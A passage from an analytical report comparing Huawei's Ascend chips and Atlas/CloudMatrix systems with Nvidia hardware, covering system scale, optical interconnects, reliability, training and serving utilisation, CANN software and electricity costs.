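| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets; 30,000 PFLOPS in FP8; due in the fourth quarter of 2027 | September: 4,096 chips; 8,000 PFLOPS; liquid-cooled version due in the third quarter of 2027 |

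In March, Huawei (2026) was still advertising the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips. In July, Zhou and She (2026, *From chips to systems*) saw a machine at a Shanghai conference with exactly one-eighth of the planned chips and cabinets, which matches a single pod. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) called it the industry's largest, at 1,024 chips.

By September, Huawei said that systems built from the 950 were in commercial use at scale, but 杨's summary of the speech doesn't give their size. They probably had far fewer than 8,192 chips. 王 (2026), in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布*, reports that Huawei called the new 4,096-chip Atlas 960 the largest system in the industry, which would be wrong if Huawei had already delivered an 8,192-chip Atlas 950.

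The cut to the Atlas 960's size matters less than the chip counts suggest, because each Ascend 960 is twice as fast as a 950 in FP8. Its 4,096 chips provide the 8,000 PFLOPS that Huawei had promised from 8,192 of the older chips, but that is still only about a quarter of the computing power in the 2025 plan. Huawei's event page calls the system the Atlas 960E, so the 15,488-chip version could still appear as a separate product.

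The smaller size weakens Huawei's comparisons with Nvidia. Xu said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next rack and 6.7 times the computing power. (Nvidia counted logic dies when it named that rack NVL144. The rack has 72 finished chips, so the first ratio should be 114.) But the 1,024-chip machine has slightly less FP8 computing power than one of those racks, whose 72 Rubin chips provide 17.5 PFLOPS each, or 1,260 PFLOPS in total.

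Huawei's claim of up to a million linked chips refers to a cluster of many Atlas 960s rather than a single system. According to 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, a two-tier network could connect up to 512,000 chips, and a more elaborate network could connect up to a million. A cluster of 512,000 chips would contain 125 separate systems. A million chips is two-thirds of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

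TechNode and 杨 report that the more than 1,000 systems Huawei has deployed use the 910C, while 董 says they use the 950. The 910C is much more likely. 王's newspaper reported in a July headline that more than 750 of the 384-chip systems were in use, which fits a rise to 1,000 by September. A thousand Atlas 950 systems of the size shown in July would need about a million chips, nearly all the 950 chips that Epoch AI expects for the whole year.

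### Near-packaged optics

Electrical signals weaken as they cross a circuit board, and faster signals weaken over shorter distances. Ordinary optical modules plug in at the edge of the board, so the signal has to travel that far before it becomes light. Near-packaged optics puts the converter that turns the signal into light right beside the chip, and co-packaged optics puts it inside the chip's package. 王 explains that co-packaged optics performs best, but that operators usually can't replace a failed converter by itself, which they can do with near-packaged optics.

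Huawei's near-packaged converter, Hi-ONE, has 36 channels of 200 gigabits per second, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers*. That makes 7.2 terabits per second. (The press release from Huawei (2026) says 7.2 "TB/s", which would normally mean terabytes and be eight times too high.)

Huawei says that 5,500 Hi-ONEs in an Atlas 960 replace 48,000 ordinary modules of 800 gigabits per second and save more than 550 kilowatts. At 7.2 terabits per second each, the Hi-ONEs have a total capacity of 39,600 terabits per second, close to the 38,400 of the modules they replace. The saving is about 11 watts per module replaced, or 134 watts per Ascend chip. It is a saving over the same system built with ordinary modules, not over an earlier product.

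Hi-ONE is also new. Telecompaper reported that Huawei would first deploy a slower, 3.2-terabit version later in 2026, so operators will have little experience with the technology when the Atlas 960 arrives.

### Failures and assembly

The more parts a system has, the more often one of them fails. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes.

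Liao and colleagues estimate that the network of an 8,192-chip non-blocking system would fail 633 times a year, or about every 14 hours. Optical links would cause 574 of those failures. UB-Mesh, which uses mostly copper links, would fail 89 times a year, or about every four days. If each repair took 75 minutes, the non-blocking system would be available 91.6% of the time and UB-Mesh 98.8%. These figures exclude failures of the Ascend chips. To cover those, UB-Mesh adds a spare chip to every rack of 64, so an 8,192-chip system would need 128 extra Ascends.

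The Atlas 950 may be less reliable than this estimate suggests, because Xu says it links all its cabinets optically, while the paper's design uses copper between neighbouring racks. Xu also says Huawei has made optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault. If so, optics would no longer cause most failures. For the Atlas 960, Huawei promises twice the running time between failures and 99.8% availability, or about 18 hours of downtime a year. Only records from working systems can confirm these figures.

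Nvidia's experience shows why such claims need testing. It announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say the system cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable, and blame its many transceivers and two tiers of switches. The CloudMatrix has both. Huawei has nonetheless deployed it in large numbers, perhaps because its customers can't buy Nvidia's best systems and will accept the drawbacks.

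Larger systems are also harder to assemble. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip Blackwell rack. A full Atlas 950 would have over 100 times as many chips and cover 1,000 square metres. This may be one reason Huawei has started with smaller versions, although a shortage of 950DTs or customers' budgets could explain it equally well.

### Larger systems from Google and Nvidia

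Google, like Huawei, can link thousands of chips. In April 2025 it announced that up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips could form one pod with 42,500 PFLOPS in FP8, more than five times the planned computing power of a full-size Atlas 950. Five months later, Xu claimed that the 384-chip system was the world's largest SuperPoD, which is true only if Google's pods don't count. Google links each chip directly to six neighbours in a grid known as a 3D torus. Liao and colleagues argue that this type of network is cheap but has less bandwidth between chips and is poorly suited to models with many experts, so the larger pod isn't necessarily the better system.

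Nvidia is increasing the number of chips per domain more slowly. Epoch AI expects it to offer a 576-chip domain in 2028 with Rubin Ultra, and possibly a 1,152-chip domain with the next generation. At the 38 PFLOPS per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Rubin Ultra, 576 chips would provide about 22,000 PFLOPS in FP4, compared with 16,000 for the 4,096-chip Atlas 960. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia could also build a layered network for thousands of chips, but has less reason to accept the drawbacks because its chips are strong enough for most of the heavy traffic to stay within one rack.

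Other Chinese companies are building large systems. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that almost every maker of computing hardware at the July conference displayed one, including ZTE, MetaX and Sugon.

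## How much of the rated performance models obtain

Utilisation can change the length of a training run as much as the number of chips does. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, needed about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 950DTs has a rated speed of 10,000 PFLOPS in FP8, at which it would complete 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. The same run would take 33 days at 35% utilisation and 58 days at 20%. At 20%, a developer would need 17,500 chips to finish in 33 days.

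Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the speed of training:

utilisation = tokens processed per second × operations per token ÷ rated operations per second

Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter (weight) the model uses on that token, two to run the model and four to work out how to correct it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% of the chips' rated performance, and explains why large jobs fall short. Exchanging data can take 10–15% of the time even with 64 chips. If developers divide the model's layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line, they lose another 15–25% while the line fills and empties.

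Many real jobs on Nvidia chips get well below 40% of rated performance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for training on B300s, or 18% when slow periods after restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on older A100s, with a peak of 31%, and about 8% in a later stage of training. Utilisation also depends on the type of model. In *TurboGR* (2026), a study of recommendation models on the Ascend 910B, it ranged from 0.4% for a tiny model to 39% for a larger one.

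Developers also use different rated speeds to calculate the percentage they obtain. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's 384-chip system, uses about 353 trillion operations per second, probably for one of the 910C's two dies. The 910C is usually rated at 800 trillion, or 400 trillion per die. A training run that reaches 35% of the lower figure reaches only 31% of the higher one.

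### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed measurements of Ascend chips serving a large model come from a June 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, and the rest work for SiliconFlow, a company that serves models.

DeepSeek-R1 ran on 160 chips for decode and another 96 for prefill. When 90% of a prompt had appeared before, fetching stored KV caches instead of recalculating them made prefill 2.28 times as fast.

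Because the 910C has no FP8 circuits, the DeepSeek model was converted to INT8, which stores each number as an 8-bit integer. The 910C can do about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, nearly twice its 16-bit speed. The converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks, so the lack of FP8 hinders serving less than the chip's ratings suggest.

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips.

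| Chip and source of the figures | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Time per token in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 | About 50 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's performance profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | About 50 ms |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode, although its rated 8-bit speed is 76% of the H100's. Serving DeepSeek-R1 takes about two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses per token. By that count, the 910C reached 28% of its rated speed in prefill and 10% in decode, compared with 24% and 8% for the H100. Huawei's software was therefore at least as good as SGLang at this one task.

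The comparison has several weaknesses. Zuo and colleagues tuned their system for months but took the Nvidia figures from other people's tests, which used larger batches in decode. Both the 910C and H100 decode results assume that the model correctly predicts an extra token 70% of the time. The H100 was an old chip by 2025, and such figures soon become outdated as software improves. Epoch AI cites a test in which one of Nvidia's newer racks produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

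Response time has a large effect on these numbers. At 49 milliseconds per token, each user receives about 20 tokens a second, and the chip produces 1,943 tokens a second in total. When Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds, each user received 67 tokens a second, but the chip's total fell to 538. An operator who quotes only the higher total could make a slow service look efficient.

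Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives a less favourable figure for the 910C, 60% of an H100's performance in serving. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* says that DeepSeek's reports have since been deleted and that details are unavailable. It adds that 60% is about the ratio of the two chips' rated 16-bit speeds, and that the H100 can double its speed by using FP8. At the 910C's usual rating of 0.8 PFLOPS, however, the 16-bit ratio would be 81%. The 60% figure is too poorly documented to outweigh the later CloudMatrix results, even though those come from Huawei.

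### Tests of the Ascend 950

There is less independent evidence on the 950. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR in October. They timed how quickly its cores could fetch data and found two groups of cores that match the chip's two logic dies. They also found versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, because Huawei sells packages that miss the full specification. Two buyers of a 950PR may therefore get different speeds.

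The earliest evidence on serving comes from April 2026, when DeepSeek released its V4 model. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) say in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that Huawei's software ran V4 well on the day of its release and that DeepSeek has served part of its traffic on Huawei chips since then. The only other software ready that day was Nvidia's, which had been the only one ready when DeepSeek released its previous generation.

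Shan and colleagues based much of their analysis on Huawei's own recording of V4 running on 950DTs, presumably early samples. The recording shows that Huawei overlaps calculation with communication, which is good practice, but not how fast the chip is compared with Nvidia's. In June, Shan and colleagues promised to compare the 950DT with the H200 and B200 using the same tests.

Until such results are available, estimates have to rely on models. In Cunningham's model, a B300 in one of Nvidia's GB300 systems has 2.9–3.3 times the serving speed of a 950DT. That is plausible, since it lies between Nvidia's twofold lead in memory speed and its 4.5-fold lead in FP8 arithmetic. But Cunningham expects a real Ascend fleet to process only 45–70% as many tokens as the model predicts, because of failures, network delays and uneven demand.

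### Models trained on Chinese chips

Announcements that a model was "trained on Ascend" can refer to very different amounts of work. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized for weeks. Post-training then improves the model using much less data or by having it attempt tasks and learn from the results. Adapting a finished model for serving involves no training.

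The table uses Epoch AI's account of the R2 attempt and Cunningham's account of LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4. The Pangu and Xing figures come from their developers' papers, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) and *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, covers the later work on V4, and Li (2026), *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, covers the plan for V5.

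| Model | Developer | Work on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | DeepSeek | Attempted training; no run completed | Ascend |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Huawei | Full training | About 6,000 Ascends |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Meituan | Full training | More than 50,000, probably 910B-class |
| Xing 4 (285 billion parameters), 2026 | China Telecom | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| V4, 2026 | DeepSeek | Adaptation for serving; some training, stage unknown | Ascend |
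| V4, further work, 2026 | Huawei-led team | Post-training | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| V5 | DeepSeek | Full training planned for 2027 | Ascend 950s |

DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is the strongest evidence against using them for training. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also say Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The problem may have been reliability more than speed. Tom's Hardware quotes Yuchen Jin as saying that long-term training reliability is a critical weakness of Chinese processors.

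Pangu shows that Huawei's chips can train a large model when Huawei itself runs the training. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 30% utilisation, which is respectable compared with the Nvidia examples above. Its developers used simulations to choose a model shape that suited the hardware, so another company's model might achieve lower utilisation. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative improvement for a smaller model, which would raise 20% utilisation to 27%, for example.

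A weaker chip can deliver less computation even when it runs at a higher percentage of its rated performance. A 910C at 30% utilisation delivers about 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while a B300 at 21%, the figure in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, delivers about 470 trillion.

By 2026, companies other than Huawei had also completed large training runs. Meituan's was the largest, and the company says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers that it was a 910B or something similar. If so, training would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on the whole cluster.

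That estimate implies that each chip delivered about 17% of its rated speed over the entire period, if a 910B is half as fast as a 910C. This is lower than 30% mainly because Cunningham assumes the cluster was productive for only part of the time. Utilisation figures often leave out stoppages, and Meituan hasn't published how many it had. The estimate therefore shows that the run was feasible, but not how efficient it was.

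China Telecom's work shows more clearly what developers have to do to use Ascend well. According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, the 910C is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at simpler calculations and at reading memory. China Telecom therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. Training without the assembly-line arrangement of layers added 16%.

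Even the ordinary processors that assign work to the Ascends can slow them down. China Telecom reserved some of these processors' cores for training, which sped it up by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. With more chips, there is a greater chance that one of them runs late and delays the rest. All these figures are gains over China Telecom's own earlier setups, so they can't be compared directly with Pangu's 30%.

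DeepSeek-V4 is a weaker example of training on Chinese chips than its close connection with Huawei suggests. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported some use of Ascend in its training, but Huawei didn't say at which stage. The 1,000-chip project came after DeepSeek had released the model. It changed all the model's weights, as the title of *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which may describe the same project, also indicates. But pre-training is a harder test. Feng (2026), who reported the project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, says Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in serving models but still struggle with training.

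More developers are now trying to train models on Chinese chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on them, including the image generator GLM-Image. Huawei counts more than 40 trained on Ascend from the start, according to 杨, but we can't tell from that total how large they are. A successful V5 would be more convincing, because DeepSeek would be trusting Ascend with its main model after having failed with R2. Training V5 on Ascend is still only a plan, which TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes to industry sources cited by a Chinese newspaper.

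### Huawei's claim of 35% in a 100,000-chip cluster

According to 李, the Huawei executive Yang Chaobin said in September 2026 that the company's network raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%. That is a 1.75-fold gain, smaller than the simulated 2.75-fold gain that Huawei announced at the same event for a cluster of the same size.

The two claims are hard to reconcile. A 2.75-fold gain starting from 20% would give 55%, and one ending at 35% would have to start from about 13%. Huawei may have compared different setups, or someone may have turned "1.75 times as high" into "1.75 times higher", which would mean 2.75 times as high.

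Huawei's explanation fits a 1.75-fold gain better than a 2.75-fold one. It said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of conventional servers. Eliminating a 40% delay would make training 1.67 times as fast. A 1.75-fold gain requires cutting training time by 43%, and a 2.75-fold gain requires cutting it by 64%. "More than 40%" could mean 64%, but that would be an odd way to put it. Even for the 1.75-fold gain, the new network would have to eliminate nearly all the communication delay, unless it also saved time in other ways.

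Utilisation of 35% would be good for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but none of the Ascend training runs described above was that large. Pangu's 30% came from a cluster one-seventeenth the size. Until a developer publishes the tokens processed per second in a real run, 35% is best treated as a target. Cunningham found a similar problem with an earlier Huawei claim of a 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation, which gave no starting figure.

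### What CANN lacks

CANN turns a model into instructions that an Ascend chip can run. It includes a compiler, routines for exchanging data between chips, and kernels, which are small programs for single steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A badly written kernel can leave most of a chip idle. New models often need new kernels, and someone has to write them for each type of chip.

Huawei released CANN in 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. Nvidia's customers have included the leading AI companies, whose work exposes slow kernels, compiler faults and communication problems that Nvidia can fix. Huawei has had few such customers. Developers also often had to rewrite their kernels for Ascend chips until the 950 added support for CUDA's programming style.

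CANN's outside community is growing but small. Huawei says CANN has more than 5,200 active developers a month, and that 61% of its developers now come from outside the company. Huawei began publishing the code in August 2025, and developers can now install Ascend support directly from the website of PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models.

DeepSeek may matter more than thousands of casual users. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend versions of several of its own tools, including kernels and TileLang, a language for writing them. Shan and Patel describe this as a trade, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

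Epoch AI makes a broader version of this argument. Export controls push Chinese laboratories towards Ascend, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to get the most out of each one. In doing so they find faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more users. Chinese laboratories may also be more willing than American ones to share designs and code with Huawei, since they often publish their models.

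Software can improve quickly when a company has a strong enough reason to improve it. AMD's chips could barely run V4 when DeepSeek released it, producing one or two tokens a second for each user. Shan and colleagues measured a more than 100-fold improvement within a month. But gains that large are possible only from a very bad start, and they don't show that a company can catch up with Nvidia once it has fixed the obvious faults.

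Some of the savings that scarcity encourages have little to do with CANN. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax redesigned its M4 model because it was short of computing power. MiniMax's founder said the model had become 55 times as efficient in two months, partly because it now uses only 0.2% of the data in some calculations. A company with Nvidia chips could copy much of the redesign.

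A shortage of chips can also slow the process, because engineers need spare ones for experiments. Chinese laboratories also still prefer Nvidia chips when they have the choice. Cunningham says DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. As long as they do, Huawei misses the work it would learn the most from.

### The 2026 total with a penalty

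Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2026 assumes that Ascends and Nvidia's chips have the same utilisation. If Ascends average 30%, as in Huawei's best documented large run, and Nvidia's chips reach the 40% that developers aim for, Huawei's total should fall by a quarter.

Cunningham's model implies a larger penalty for training. In it, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs take 49 days to do a job that 50,000 of Nvidia's B300s could finish in about five. Over the whole run, including stoppages, the Ascends would deliver 11% of their rated FP8 speed and the Nvidia chips 25%, a penalty of slightly more than half.

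A penalty of half is probably too large for serving, given the CloudMatrix results, so one of the cases below does not apply it to the 950PR, Huawei's prefill chip, which accounts for 375,000 of the total.

| Assumption | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents, after the penalty | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Same utilisation as Nvidia | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| A quarter lower for all chips | 660,000 | 2.9% |
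| Half as high, except for the 950PR | 630,000 | 2.7% |
| Half as high for all chips | 440,000 | 1.9% |

The two middle cases are the most plausible, so Huawei's useful output in 2026 is probably a little under 3% of Nvidia's. The Nvidia runs at around 21% utilisation suggest the penalty could be smaller. But better software can't close a gap this large. Even if every Ascend ran at 100% utilisation and Nvidia's chips stayed at 40%, Huawei's useful output would still be just under 10% of Nvidia's.

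## Whether cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips

Low electricity prices could help China offset the cost of the extra energy that Ascend chips use for each calculation, and a plentiful supply could let it run chips that would otherwise be switched off. People who cite China's power advantage often conflate price and supply, but a country can have either advantage without the other.

### Energy per operation

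Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts, including its network, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing by 16-bit speed gives 1.87 watts per TFLOPS (a trillion operations per second) for Huawei's system and 0.81 for Nvidia's, so each operation takes 2.3 times as much energy on Huawei's. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5, probably because they assumed a draw of about 600 kilowatts. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also uses the 600-kilowatt figure.

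Huawei lists its newer cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips at about 100 kilowatts, with 31.1 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats and 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8. Nvidia's *Vera Rubin NVL72* gives 1,260 PFLOPS in FP8 for the company's newer rack of 72 Rubin chips. Hashrate Index puts that rack's power at 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on the setting.

| System | Power | Watts per TFLOPS, 16-bit | Watts per TFLOPS, FP8 | Watts per TB/s of memory speed |
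|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 0.81 | About 0.4 | 252 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 190–230 kW | 0.66–0.80 | 0.15–0.18 | 120–145 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 559 kW | 1.87 | 1.87 | 455 |
| Atlas 950, one cabinet (950DT) | About 100 kW | 3.2 | 1.7 | 390 |

The FP8 figures are based on the assumption that the GB200 runs FP8 models at twice its 16-bit speed and the 910C runs them at its 16-bit speed.

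By these ratings, Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, needs about 70% more energy than the 910C for each 16-bit operation, because it is slower at 16-bit work and uses slightly more power. Its share of the cabinet's power is 1.56 kilowatts, compared with 1.46 for each 910C in a CloudMatrix. It does better than the 910C in FP8 and memory speed, but only by 10–15%.

The 100 kilowatts may be the most that a cabinet can draw rather than its usual load, which would make the 950DT look less efficient than it is. But the figure excludes the cabinets that hold the network switches. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, counts one switch cabinet for every four compute cabinets in the full-size Atlas 950. Huawei's air-cooled server is even less efficient, partly because it uses a slower version of the chip. It holds eight 950DTs and draws up to 14.5 kilowatts, according to Huawei, or 2.3 watts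 per TFLOPS in FP8.

The 950DT needs four to five times as much energy as Rubin per 16-bit operation, nine to eleven times as much per FP8 operation, and about three times as much per unit of memory speed.

Memory speed is probably the best guide to how much energy a chip uses to generate answers. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, analysed tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Rubin rack. Running DeepSeek-R1, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as Nvidia's previous rack, the GB300, when each user received at most 100 tokens a second. That is close to Rubin's gain in memory speed per watt over the GB200, and much less than its gain in FP8 arithmetic.

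Rubin's lead grew to about four times at 200 tokens a second. Nvidia advertises a gain of 5.4 times, which Epoch AI repeats. That figure matches the result at 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB300 can barely reach.

### What electricity costs in each country

The electricity cost of an operation is the energy it uses multiplied by the price of that energy. The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as the GB200 rack, so its electricity cost is lower only if the Chinese price is below about 43% of the American one (1 ÷ 2.3).

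Published prices don't settle whether China's electricity is cheap enough to make up for inefficient chips, as estimates of its discount relative to America range from 30% to about two-thirds. Zheng (2026), in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* in the state-run China Daily, cites a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centres pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. The Economist also gives 3 cents, from official figures, but says this is around half of what many American data centres pay. Ma's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* translates a Weijin Research analysis that compares 5.6 cents in China's subsidised computing hubs with an American industrial average of 9.1. ChinaTalk assumes 6 cents for China and 9 for America. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites Bank of America analysts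 who say that Chinese industrial bills are 30% lower on average.

The last two columns of the table show each price ratio multiplied by the energy ratios above, using a factor of ten for the 950DT against Rubin in FP8. A number below 1 means electricity per operation is cheaper in China.

| Source | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a share of American | CloudMatrix against GB200 | 950DT against Rubin, FP8 |
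|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | 3 cents | About 9 cents | 33% | 0.8 | About 3 |
| The Economist | 3 cents | About 6 cents | 50% | 1.2 | About 5 |
| Ma | 5.6 cents | 9.1 cents | 62% | 1.4 | About 6 |
| ChinaTalk | 6 cents | 9 cents | 67% | 1.5 | About 7 |
| Reuters | Not given | Not given | 70% | 1.6 | About 7 |

Huawei's electricity costs are lower only for the older pair of systems, and only when the lowest Chinese electricity price is compared with a high American one. At those prices, a 950DT would about break even with Rubin on electricity costs when memory speed is the limit, because it needs about three times the energy but electricity costs a third as much.

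Prices also differ a lot within China. *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, quoted 5 cents in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu and 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. The 25 cents is hard to reconcile with the other reports, and He may have meant a retail price or what a landlord charges tenants. According to Weijin's analysis, industrial power in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the coast. If the western price is about 5.6 cents, the coastal price is about 8, which is close to the American average.

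Subsidies explain some of the lowest electricity prices. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the power bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips were expensive to run. Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency*, adds from the same report that these chips are 30–50% less power-efficient than the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the price of power would cancel the extra cost. The largest subsidies therefore look about big enough to remove the H20's advantage in power costs.

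The lowest reported price, 3 cents, may already include the subsidy, because it is half of 6 cents, so it shouldn't be halved again. A subsidy also lowers the data centre's bill but not what China as a whole spends on the electricity, because the local government pays the rest.

### Electricity as a share of the total cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing in either country. A 950DT draws 1.56 kilowatts at full power, so running it all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $820, excluding cooling. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for the chip, according to Reuters, or about 45 times that annual electricity cost.

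The same is true of whole systems. ChinaTalk puts the price of a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million and a GB200 rack at $2.6 million. The table shows these prices divided by 16-bit speed, with the cost of three years of electricity at full power added.

| Cost per PFLOPS | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $26,700 | $14,400 |
| Electricity for three years | $2,900 (at 6 cents) | $1,900 (at 9 cents) |
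| Total | $29,600 | $16,300 |

Huawei's system costs 1.8 times as much per PFLOPS as Nvidia's. Even with free electricity, it would cost 1.6 times as much. To match Nvidia's total cost per PFLOPS with electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, Huawei would have to halve the system's price to about $4 million.

ChinaTalk also models a complete 400-megawatt data centre in each country over three years:

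| | China, CloudMatrix 384 | United States, GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4 billion |
| AI systems | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Electricity | About $350 million | Just under $600 million |
| Staff | $33 million | $184 million |
| Usable speed in training | 128,000 PFLOPS | 248,000 PFLOPS |

Electricity is about 5% of the total cost in China and 6% in the United States. China saves far more on construction than on power, but inefficient chips cancel out that saving too. A data centre has to provide power and cooling for every kilowatt its chips draw, so chips that use more energy per operation also require more construction. Construction costs about $18,800 per usable PFLOPS in China and $16,100 in the United States, even though each megawatt costs 40% less to build in China. ChinaTalk's total cost for China is a third lower than for the United States, but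 its cost per usable PFLOPS is about 30% higher.

SemiAnalysis's cost estimates support the same conclusion. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour. At 3.2 kilowatts and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for about 29 cents of that, or 8%.

Baidu's Henry He gave a much higher share, saying power can make up about 35% of the cost of serving models. The price he gave for Beijing and Shanghai, 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, may explain this. At that price, three years of electricity for one 910C in a CloudMatrix would cost about $9,600, while the chip's share of the system's price is about $20,800. Electricity would be roughly a third of the total. It would also be a high share for an operator who had already paid off older chips. Neither case applies to a company buying new Ascends for a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

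For the 950DT, the purchase price matters far more than the electricity price. The next table compares the cost of FP8 speed over three years for the 950DT and Nvidia's B300. The B300 figures use Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per chip, an American electricity price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a power draw of 2 kilowatts per chip, which is the figure for a chip in the GB200 rack.

| Price of a 950DT | Cost relative to a B300, Chinese power at 6 cents | At 3 cents | With free power |
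|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 2.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| $37,000 (quoted in September 2026) | 4.0 times | 3.8 times | 3.7 times |

Halving the electricity price saves a 950DT's owner about $1,200 over three years, much less than the $17,000 difference between the chip price Epoch AI assumes and the one Huawei quotes.

Nvidia's prices are also rising. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that some of Nvidia's largest customers have heard that servers shipped from early 2027 will cost over 15% more in many cases. A 15% rise would add $6,000 to the price of a $40,000 chip, more than three years of electricity for the chip, and would narrow the fourfold gap to about 3.5 times.

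Cost comparisons like these may not change what Chinese companies buy. Tom's Hardware points out that they can't get the GB200 rack, so they will accept a high power bill to get the computing power. The comparisons matter more when Chinese companies compete abroad on the price of AI services, where Weijin expects that subsidies alone won't sustain an advantage.

### How much power China has to spare

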